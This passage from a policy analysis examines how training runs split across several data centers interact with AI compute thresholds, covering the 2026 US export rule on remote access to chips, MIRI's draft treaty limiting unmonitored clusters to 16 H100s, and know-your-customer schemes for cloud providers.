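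The same wording causes difficulty when companies train the same model one after another. If company A trains a model with 0.9×10²⁶ operations and an independent company B adds 0.2×10²⁶, the finished model has taken 1.1×10²⁶ operations. In California and New York, each company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it has not used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. A single company that did the same training at two sites could not make that argument.

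## The 2026 US export rule that adds up linked data centers

A US export rule in force since November 19, 2026 applies a threshold to the combined computing capacity of several sites. California's SB 1047 and the federal reporting proposal of September 2024 would also have counted machines at several sites as one cluster, but neither took effect. The 2026 rule determines when a company needs a government license to send AI chips abroad, or to let certain foreign customers use chips already there. It creates no general duty to report training runs and places no requirements on an American developer that trains its own model in the United States.

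*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the bureau collects comments and considers changes. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

In October 2023 the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The bureau's advice seemed to allow such rentals. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau had concluded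 in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls.

The new rule therefore looks at who uses the chips as well as where they are.

### When a company needs a license

Under section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, a company needs a license when all of the following are true.

1. It exports, reexports or transfers a covered item. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Covered items include advanced AI chips such as the H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.
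2. The item is going to a data center outside the United States.
3. That data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", either alone or together with linked data centers.
4. The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The term "covered customer" is used here for such a company.
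5. The company making the shipment or transfer has "knowledge" of all this.

The bureau decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

The second condition leaves a large gap. National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to computing power that a Chinese company rents there. A covered customer could train the reference run's model at four American sites without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. The 2024 proposal for cloud customers would have dealt with that case, but the bureau never finalized it.

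The rule continues to apply to chips abroad after delivery. Suppose a foreign data center buys chips for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese company. The bureau treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty to comply falls on whoever possesses the hardware, even if someone else imported it, and that American operators of foreign data centers are not exempt.

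"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as it did in the 2024 cloud proposal. To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip supplier must find out how the data center checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a license must tell the recipient that later renting more than the limit to covered customers would require a license.

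### What 12,000,000 TPP means

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The formula is

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers.

Twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps is the ordinary count of operations, so TPP is a chip's peak speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. For an H100 this gives:

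16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two formats give the same result because halving the bit length doubles the chip's speed, so TPP avoids the number-format ambiguity in the 2023 executive order. The figure of 15,832 also matches the chip's speeds without sparsity.

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the 12,000,000 TPP limit, as do 334 of the newer B200 chips. The limit is equivalent to about 7.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, less than a hundredth of the executive order's limit for a cluster. It is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that each customer could have received every year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export rule that the government never enforced and has now repealed.

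The limit applies to the access that covered customers receive, which can be much less than the data center's full capacity. A site with 30,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to one Chinese company provides 11.1 million TPP of covered access and stays below the limit. It is less clear whether another 700 rented to a second, unrelated Chinese company would count toward the same total. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to access by covered "companies", which suggests adding the two, while Legal 500 describes access by "an entity", so a cautious operator would add them.

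### The definition of linked data centers

Legal 500 quotes the rule's main definition of linked data centers, under which "networking infrastructure" connects the "physical and virtual facilities" of several data centers "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". National Law Review quotes a further phrase that extends the term to "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure".

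Unlike the executive order's cluster clause, none of this wording sets a limit on location or a minimum link speed.

Suppose an operator has two linked sites in a foreign country and rents 400 H100s at each to a Chinese company.

One site: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Both sites: 2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP

The two sites exceed the limit only when counted together, so a supplier that knows the facts needs a license to ship covered chips to either one. The table compares this split with other ways to divide the chips.

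| H100s rented to covered customers | TPP per site (millions) | TPP for all sites (millions) | Over the limit if linked | Over the limit if not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 at each of two sites | 5.9 | 11.7 | no | no |
| 400 at each of two sites | 6.3 | 12.7 | yes | no |
| 200 at each of four sites | 3.2 | 12.7 | yes | no |
| 30,000 at each of four sites | 475 | 1,900 | yes | yes |

The last row shows the reference run. If a covered customer rented the run's four sites abroad, each would be at about 40 times the limit, whether or not the sites were linked. To bring each site below the limit, the customer would have to spread the 120,000 chips over 159 data centers that did not count as linked.

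Running one small site for longer would not help much either. At 40% utilization, 757 H100s perform about 0.7×10²⁵ operations in nine months, which is below even the EU's threshold. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The low limit therefore largely avoids that weakness in the executive order's cluster clause.

### Does an occasional exchange link two sites?

Two sites of 400 chips that train one model synchronously would almost certainly count as linked. The case is less clear with low-communication training, in which the sites might exchange results only every half hour.

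The operator could argue that this is not balancing workloads, which in cloud computing usually means moving jobs from busy machines to idle ones. Here, each site keeps its own share of the training data throughout. Because the definition joins its three activities with "and", the operator could then say that not doing one of them is enough to fall outside it.

The bureau could answer that dividing one job between two sites is a way of balancing it, and that giving both sites the same updated parameters replicates data. The sites also produce a single model, which fits "a unified whole" fairly well. The bureau's argument seems stronger, especially because the definition sets no minimum for how often the sites communicate. It is weaker if the sites exchange results only once, at the end, though that would probably produce a worse model. They could do this without a network, since the two-terabyte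 model in the earlier traffic example fits on a portable disk.

This argument would not matter for many operators, because cloud companies commonly connect their data centers so that customers' work and data can move between them. The operator's own network still links these sites when a customer chooses a training method that uses the network less.

The same wording can cover customers who never split a training run. A Chinese retailer might use 400 H100s at one site to run a chatbot and 400 at another to analyze images. If the operator's sites are linked, the retailer has access to 12.7 million TPP, the same as a developer training one model on all 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to assess whether the bureau might add their computing power together, and whether to separate the computing power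 that serves covered customers. Using separate machines for those customers would make their access easier to count, but it would reduce the total only if the operator also cut the connection between the sites.

It is also unclear whether chips at a linked site in the United States count toward the total. If an operator links 400 chips in Texas with 400 in Brazil, the Texas chips need no license, but the definition might still count them when a supplier ships more chips to Brazil. The words "across linked data centers" support counting them, but the operator could reply that the whole section concerns foreign data centers.

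### Two sites with different operators

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that operate as a single pooled resource. That description fits two sites run by one cloud company, but less so a Chinese company that rents 400 H100s from one operator in Malaysia and 400 from another in Brazil, then connects them over the internet with its own software.

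The bureau could argue that the customer has made the two sites into one pool, and that a digital link is enough. Each operator could reply that its data center shares nothing with the other, and that a customer's private arrangement does not turn two competitors' facilities into a unified whole. The operators probably have the better case, because the quoted wording doesn't require common ownership but seems to concern how the data centers themselves are connected. Legal 500's conclusion that operators cannot escape the limit by splitting capacity is right for a single operator, but a customer who splits capacity between operators has a better chance of escaping it.

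Even if the two sites count as linked, the supplier must also know that they are. The Malaysian and Brazilian operators could each truthfully report one Chinese customer with 400 H100s, or 6.3 million TPP. The required checks cover who owns and controls the customers, and would not normally reveal where else those customers rent chips.

The customer knows the full arrangement, but the licensing duty falls on those who ship or hold the hardware. Unless the operators compare their customers, the company best placed to notice may be a chip or server supplier that sells to both, because it would receive the same customer's name from each, whereas separate suppliers would each receive the name only once. The shared supplier might then be aware of a high probability that the sites were working together, especially if both rentals began on the same day.

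An operator with several sites can count the chips a customer rents, but it may not know whom the customer is working for. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that workloads may move between connected facilities and that intermediaries may hide the end user of the computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators' existing contracts may not give them the information they now need.

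According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers access by intermediaries, meaning customers outside the listed countries that train models for a covered company, participate in training them, or provide models to it. If three such intermediaries each rented 300 H100s at linked sites to train parts of one Chinese company's model, the access "for" that company would total 14.2 million TPP. However, the operator would have to know about all three.

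### Small data centers and the 50 percent test

A customer who keeps each site below 12,000,000 TPP may still be subject to an older control, section 744.23, which has included the words "for an entity" since October 2023. The bureau now interprets those words to cover exports on behalf of a covered company that remotely uses more than 50% of a data center's total computing power.

This interpretation matters a good deal for split runs because the 50% test has no minimum size. If the Malaysian and Brazilian data centers have only 400 H100s each and the Chinese company rents all of them, chips supplied for that purpose need a license, whether or not the sites are linked. To avoid both controls, the customer would have to rent at most 757 H100s at each unlinked site and no more than half of the site's total. Spreading the reference run over 159 sites would then require nearly every site to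 have at least 1,514 H100s.

The bureau also claims that the older wording has always had this meaning, and it advises companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the bureau's earlier advice about cloud computing can cite that advice in their defense.

A third control applies regardless of capacity. Suppliers now need a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or purpose, so dividing an order among several buildings there does not avoid the requirement. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required details, including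 the parties, the final destination, and the TPP and quantity of the chips. The bureau could learn from those reports that one American operator had bought chips for several sites, but not who later rented them.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a license if covered customers use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the company relying on the exclusion reports this to the bureau. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, for example in an online shop or on social media. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

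Because of the exclusion, compliance depends on what the chips are used for, which customer identity checks do not reveal. A customer could rent 800 H100s for a recommendation system and later start training a language model on them. The operator would need a way to detect that change even if the chips, the customer and the bill stayed the same.

WilmerHale describes the exclusion as applying when a data center provides computing power "only" for recommender systems. On that reading, if 400 chips ran a recommender system and 400 trained a language model, the exclusion would not apply and all 12.7 million TPP would count. If the recommender chips could be subtracted, the total would be 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit.

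### Doubts about the bureau's authority

WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the rule, lets the bureau regulate remote access. The bureau had previously advised that a cloud provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service was outside the export rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to access through cloud services but that Congress has not enacted. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to what many saw as a gap in the bureau's powers.

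The bureau's support for the bill suggests that it doubted its own authority, although an agency can ask for a clearer power while believing that it already has one. The government's position is that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", a line from the rule that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch.

That description is most convincing for new shipments, because a supplier that sends chips abroad is exporting goods, and the bureau already restricts exports by intended use. It is less convincing when a foreign data center rents out chips it has owned for years, because nothing crosses a border and the chips keep the same owner. If a court accepted the rule for new shipments but rejected it for later changes of use, an operator could fill two linked sites with chips for permitted customers and then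 rent the chips to a Chinese developer.

Data centers that already served covered customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster reports that they otherwise "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. The threat of restrictions may work anyway, because a data center that expects to need new chips has good reason to comply, whatever a court might decide.

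The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and companies have to comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues to raise. For split runs, the most useful change would be to specify whether data centers with different operators can be linked, and whether a connection that only the customer has set up is enough to link them.

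## A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips per unmonitored cluster

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted a treaty that would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The limit in the 2026 US export rule is 757 H100s. The draft treaty also limits the total computation of a training run, so it combines a facility-based rule with a model-based one.

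*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty. Scher and colleagues say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

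### Two limits that fit together

The draft sorts training runs by their total computation.

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

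Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match these figures. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1,979×10¹² FLOP/s × 0.50 ≈ 1.58×10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would therefore gain little by running one small site for longer, as under the export rule.

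The reference run would be illegal under the draft treaty. It would pass the banned level of compute in under six hours and finish at about 100 times that level, and each of its four sites has 1,875 times as many chips as the cluster limit allows. Splitting a run matters under this treaty only if the sites are tiny.

Covenant-72B, the low-communication run that used about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval under the draft treaty. Its 20 or so contributors had about eight B200 chips each, equal to roughly 18 H100s, so a typical contributor would also have been over the cluster limit. The draft also restricts research into distributed training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

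### Three ways to count as one cluster

The limit applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. This is surely meant to cover only chips that are combined or networked, since the draft elsewhere lets owners keep small unmonitored stocks if they don't combine or network them. Read literally, "any set" would also include unrelated chips in different countries. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions.

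| Condition | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|
| The chips are physically co-located | how many chips are in one place |
| The links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s | how fast the links are |
| The chips are networked to perform workloads together | what the chips at each place are computing, and for whom |

The executive order required both co-location and fast links. The draft treaty requires only one of them, so co-location widens the rule instead of narrowing it. The treaty covers three servers with eight H100s each if they are in the same building, even if no cable joins them. It is less clear whether it covers them if they belong to three unrelated tenants.

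The draft also specifies that the bandwidth of all the links is added up, whereas the executive order left open whether to do so. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because connections outside data centers are slower than that.

Suppose a company has 12 H100s in each of two cities, joined by an ordinary internet connection. The first two conditions don't apply, but the third does if the company trains one model on all 24 chips, no matter how rarely the sites exchange results. The third condition resembles the linked-data-center test in the US export rule, but it depends more directly on how the chips are used.

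That makes it the hardest condition to verify. An inspector who visits one of the two cities finds 12 chips, which anyone may own. To prove a violation, the inspector has to know about the other site and show that both sites were used to train the same model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that although the original definition already prohibited such training, a prohibition is not always enforceable.

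In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that a low cluster limit does not by itself rule out large distributed training runs. Rahman also works at MIRI, and his estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. He mainly recommends chip tracking, financial investigation, protection for whistleblowers and a limit on memory.

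### Why a limit on memory helps

Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. According to Rahman, a cluster just under the speed limit can have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. He recommends covering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). The rules in force or proposed elsewhere measure clusters only by speed.

Memory limits the size of the model because each site in a low-communication run normally has to store a copy of the model, plus the gradient and the optimizer's records for every parameter. Rahman estimates that 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters, at roughly 14 bytes per parameter. Without the memory limit, the largest model would have about 240 billion parameters.

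A developer can keep training a small model, but the returns diminish. Rahman measures this with the Chinchilla scaling law, which estimates the model size that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Under this law, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with 91 billion parameters, the usual shortcut gives the following.

| Training compute | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
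|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 18 trillion | 200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 183 trillion | 2,000 |

For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the model is about the right size. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be far too small, and the developer would also run out of text, since Rahman doubts that anyone has yet collected even tens of trillions of different tokens from the open web. The developer could instead divide one model among several sites, but this is less efficient and requires more sites.

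A developer could work within the memory limit by training a smaller model for longer than the scaling law recommends. Companies often do this already, because small models are cheaper to run. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of an illegal model of 10²⁵ FLOP by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for the same quality. MIRI's earlier post says the cost "nearly doubles". Under either estimate, the extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, because each one is another place where somebody might notice the illegal training.

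MIRI has added the memory limit to the draft's definitions, although an appendix still describes the limit in terms of speed alone. A small problem with the new wording is that "accelerator memory" could include the memory on ordinary graphics cards. Rahman means only the high-bandwidth memory found on specialized AI chips, so he expects the limit to spare film studios and others who use graphics cards. On the broader reading, a studio with 60 cards of 24 gigabytes each would have 1,440 gigabytes and would have to move the cards to a monitored facility.

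### Chips, money and people

Under the draft, each country would keep a register of its covered clusters, listing the location and serial numbers of their chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval before moving chips, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Tracking new chips this way is feasible mainly because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, one firm, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of advanced AI processors.

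Rahman considers chip tracking especially effective against split runs, which waste some of their computing power and so need more chips. He also recommends location checks, in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Today's chips can't do this, and engineers can add the function only to chips that already have suitable firmware. Most chips in use today would therefore remain outside such a system until they wear out.

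Financial investigators could look for the chip purchases. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for the reference run would cost $3.75 billion. Rahman compares this to enforcing money-laundering rules, where investigators look for people who break a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank report. A private company would struggle to spend billions without leaving records, but a government could hide the spending more easily.

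A training run split across many sites needs many people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. The draft would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that prevent such reports, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It would not pay them; Scher and colleagues worry that payment could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. Rahman points to a US program that gives people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and suggests similar rewards for reporting illegal training runs.

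The fourth measure in Rahman's comparison is the "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The ratings are his own judgments.

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit | medium | medium | low |
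| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

"Medium" may be too high for inspections of governments. The draft requires every member of the treaty's Executive Council to agree to an inspection, so the United States and China, its first members, could each veto inspections of their own territory. A country also faces at most 20 inspections a year, which is few if a run is split across hundreds of sites. Evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the others, though.

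### What a lower limit costs

If these measures were not enough, the coalition could lower the cluster limit. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possibility. A cluster at that limit would need four years instead of two to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a university department with two eight-chip servers in one building, the most the present limit allows, would have to hand them over to a monitored facility and use them remotely.

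Finding the owners would also become harder. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly a country could register its clusters, starting with the largest.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | day 1 | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | day 1 | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 | day 10 | somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 | day 100 | not useful |
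| 16 | 731 | year 2 | not useful |

The last row conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. To find the smallest ones, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews, informants and undercover purchases. Those methods intrude on many innocent people, unlike satellite images of large data centers.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, accepts this trade-off. Barnett, another MIRI researcher, suggests trying a memory limit first and lowering the cluster limit only if that fails, because a lower cluster limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive. He also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead. That would leave fewer small clusters to find, but small buyers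 would depend more on large cloud companies.

The limit might have to fall anyway as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues and Epoch AI both estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.2 after four to give the same protection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so within four years the limit would cover some home computers. Barnett cites other estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would make this happen within the first year.

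This is the main reason the draft treaty restricts research on better training methods as well as chips. Based on the arithmetic, a facility limit this low cannot work for long without the research restriction.

### Objections to the treaty

Critics say that countries outside the treaty could carry on. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter them even if some countries did not join. That is plausible while chip production stays concentrated, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has an emerging chip industry. MIRI also assumes that the two leading powers will join the coalition and admit each other's inspectors. Barnett considers refusal to admit inspectors a major obstacle, particularly at military sites, and warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

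Others fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because for anyone else the surveillance is a certain drawback with a speculative benefit.

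The limit of 16 chips is aimed at training, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes allowed to an unmonitored cluster. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model and copies had spread, people could run it on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues answer that the world should stop before anyone trains such a model. Barnett agrees, but says nobody knows how to recognize that point in advance.

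## Whether a regulator can tell that separate sites trained one model

Under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, all the computation used to train a model counts, no matter how many sites share the work, but the developer does the counting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

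To check the count for a split run, a regulator has to find out which sites trained the model and how much computation each did. How hard that is depends largely on whether one company owns all the sites or a customer rents them from several providers.

### Who holds the evidence

The table compares the two arrangements for the four sites of the reference run.

| Evidence | One company owns all four sites | One customer rents from four providers |
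|---|---|---|
| Training records | the owner has all of them | the customer has all of them |
| Cloud bills | none | the customer has all of them, each provider only its own |
| Chip purchases | suppliers know how many chips the owner bought | suppliers know what each provider bought, but not who rents it |
| Customer identification | none | each provider has a file on the customer |
| Audits | an auditor can check all sites through one company | an auditor can check the customer's records but needs the providers to confirm them |
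| Staff reports | the owner's staff may know about the whole run | the customer's staff may know, the providers' staff probably don't |

The regulator could answer both questions from the developer's own records. Whoever coordinates a run has to know how many tokens each site has processed and when the sites exchanged results, so the records cover every site even if other companies own the chips. But a dishonest developer could leave a site out, and the regulator would need outside evidence to notice.

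When one company owns all four sites, there is little outside evidence of whether they trained one model, since nobody bills the company for using its own chips. Its suppliers know what it bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, estimates companies' holdings partly from suppliers' revenue, including Broadcom's for the chips Google designs itself. Such figures can show that a company had 120,000 chips, but not what it did with them. To find that out, the regulator would depend on the company's records, an audit like the one Illinois will require, or an employee who speaks up. The regulator would know whom to ask, and one demand for documents would cover all four sites.

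When a customer rents from four providers, each provider has records that the customer cannot alter, but those records cover only a quarter of the run. A provider's staff would notice one customer using 30,000 chips, but the customer's own staff are much more likely to know about the other three sites, because the team that combines the results has to work with all four.

### What a cloud bill can prove

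*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of computation. Providers would verify the customer company and the people behind it, including anyone who owns at least 25% of it. They would calculate each customer's total computation in FLOP from the chip-hours they already bill.

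That conversion is inexact because it depends on the chips' utilization. The reference run takes 72 million chip-hours, which is 2.56×10²⁶ FLOP at the chips' peak speed and 1.03×10²⁶ at 40% utilization. If utilization was below 39%, the run stayed under the 10²⁶ threshold. The bills therefore give an upper limit on the total, but a regulator cannot tell from them whether the run crossed the threshold.

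A bill also covers work that was not part of the final training run. Egan and Heim note that a project's total computation could be two to four times the training compute, because developers refine a model over many attempts. A developer billed for four sites could say that it trained the model at three of them and ran experiments at the fourth, which would put the run at 0.77×10²⁶ FLOP. The bill alone would not show whether this was true, but the regulator could check the claim against the number of parameters and tokens, or ask for the fourth site's records.

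Bills are more useful for revealing a site that the developer has not disclosed. If a developer reports 54 million chip-hours but its providers billed it for 72 million, it needs to explain the other 18 million. But the regulator can make that comparison only if it has the bills from all four providers, which requires knowing that the developer used four.

### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues use "compute structuring" to mean dividing a training run into smaller workloads, run in parallel at different cloud providers, to avoid government oversight. The term comes from banking, where some customers split up their money to avoid the reports that US banks must file on transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. US law now treats splitting money for this purpose as a crime in itself.

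Structuring does not change the developer's duties under a model-based rule, but it can keep the providers' checks from exposing a developer that fails to report. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes structuring much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

Egan and Heim suggest that a provider's system should warn when a customer reaches 50% of the threshold, and again at 80%. The table shows how much of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold each provider would record if the reference run were divided equally.

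| How the provider converts chip-hours | Two providers | Four providers | Eight providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At peak speed | 128% | 64% | 32% |
| At 40% utilization | 51% | 26% | 13% |

At 40% utilization, none of the four providers would get a warning. If they counted compute at peak speed, all four would get the first warning, but they would also overstate how much compute every other customer had used.

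A regulator could instead start customer checks at a much lower total than the model threshold. If the checks began at 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the four providers would have to identify the customer within ten days, and each of ten equal providers would have to do so by the end of the run. But more customers would go through the checks. Using 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 each. The extra checks may be acceptable, because Egan and Heim say that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team, and the provider may already check that such a customer can pay.

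### Comparing customers across providers

Even a lower threshold would produce four separate files, each describing a large but legal rental. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and Kryś and colleagues agree that structuring would otherwise be hard to detect. A provider might notice how much data a customer's machines send and to which internet addresses, but it cannot tell what the machines at the other end are doing.

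US antitrust law may restrict cloud companies from telling one another who buys what, because they could use the information to divide up customers or keep prices high. Egan and Heim ask the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance. They cite as a precedent the agencies' earlier statement that companies could properly share information about cybersecurity threats.

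They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. If one provider's large customers are firms A, B and C, and another's are C and D, the providers learn only that they share C. Each provider could then report C's chip-hours to the regulator, which would add the two figures.

This works only if both providers list C under the same name. A developer might rent through a different subsidiary each time, which is one reason to record a customer's ultimate owners as well as the account holder. The regulator could avoid much of the antitrust problem by collecting the lists itself, much as the US Treasury collects reports from banks. It would still need other countries' help with foreign providers.

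The banking example also suggests that providers may not comply unless someone enforces the rules. Egan and Heim say that few banks filed the required reports in the first decade or so. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. For AI, they propose penalties, possible spot checks on customers and financial rewards for employees who report violations. They leave open whether a company that trains models on its own chips should have to keep similar records. Without such a duty, the scheme would not cover a run that one company conducts entirely at its own sites.

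The US government has not adopted such a scheme, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers never took effect. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring.

### Are compute thresholds still workable?

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks compute thresholds have problems even without split runs. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies over time. If lawmakers raise it, developers who have learned to train more efficiently can build equally capable models below the new level. Splitting a run gives developers another way to avoid checks that apply to each facility separately. Ball does not expect OpenAI or the other leading companies to hide their training this way and worries more about "some other actor". He also fears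 that government attempts to control AI development will lead people to do much of it in secret.

When Ball wrote this in 2024, he did not know whether a developer could split a run among data centers with different owners. Developers have since done so with INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, but both models are much smaller than those near the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the customer-identification proposal, and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, consider such fears overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports their argument that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the computation for a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. The companies that rent out chips already know which customers use a lot of computing power, and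 could share information to identify a customer who splits a run. Sites would be hard to build in secret because each would still be large and the fiber cables between them would require visible construction.

The point about cables applies mainly to synchronous training. With low-communication training, the reference run needs links of only 10 Gbit/s, which are unlikely to require major construction. Transformer makes a similar exception for reinforcement learning, which needs fewer updates between chips and so might not need large sites or new fiber.

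Ball argues that a rule applied to each facility separately will miss a split run. This is compatible with Heim and Pilz's argument that a government can find the run by combining information from all the providers. As of December 2026, no US rule requires competing providers to combine what they know about their customers.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to governing AI as a single technology and would rather regulate particular uses. He sees AI as a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He argues that controlling AI in general "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* had already argued in 2024 that proposals to govern AI as a whole are often unworkable or would centralize power to an extraordinary degree.

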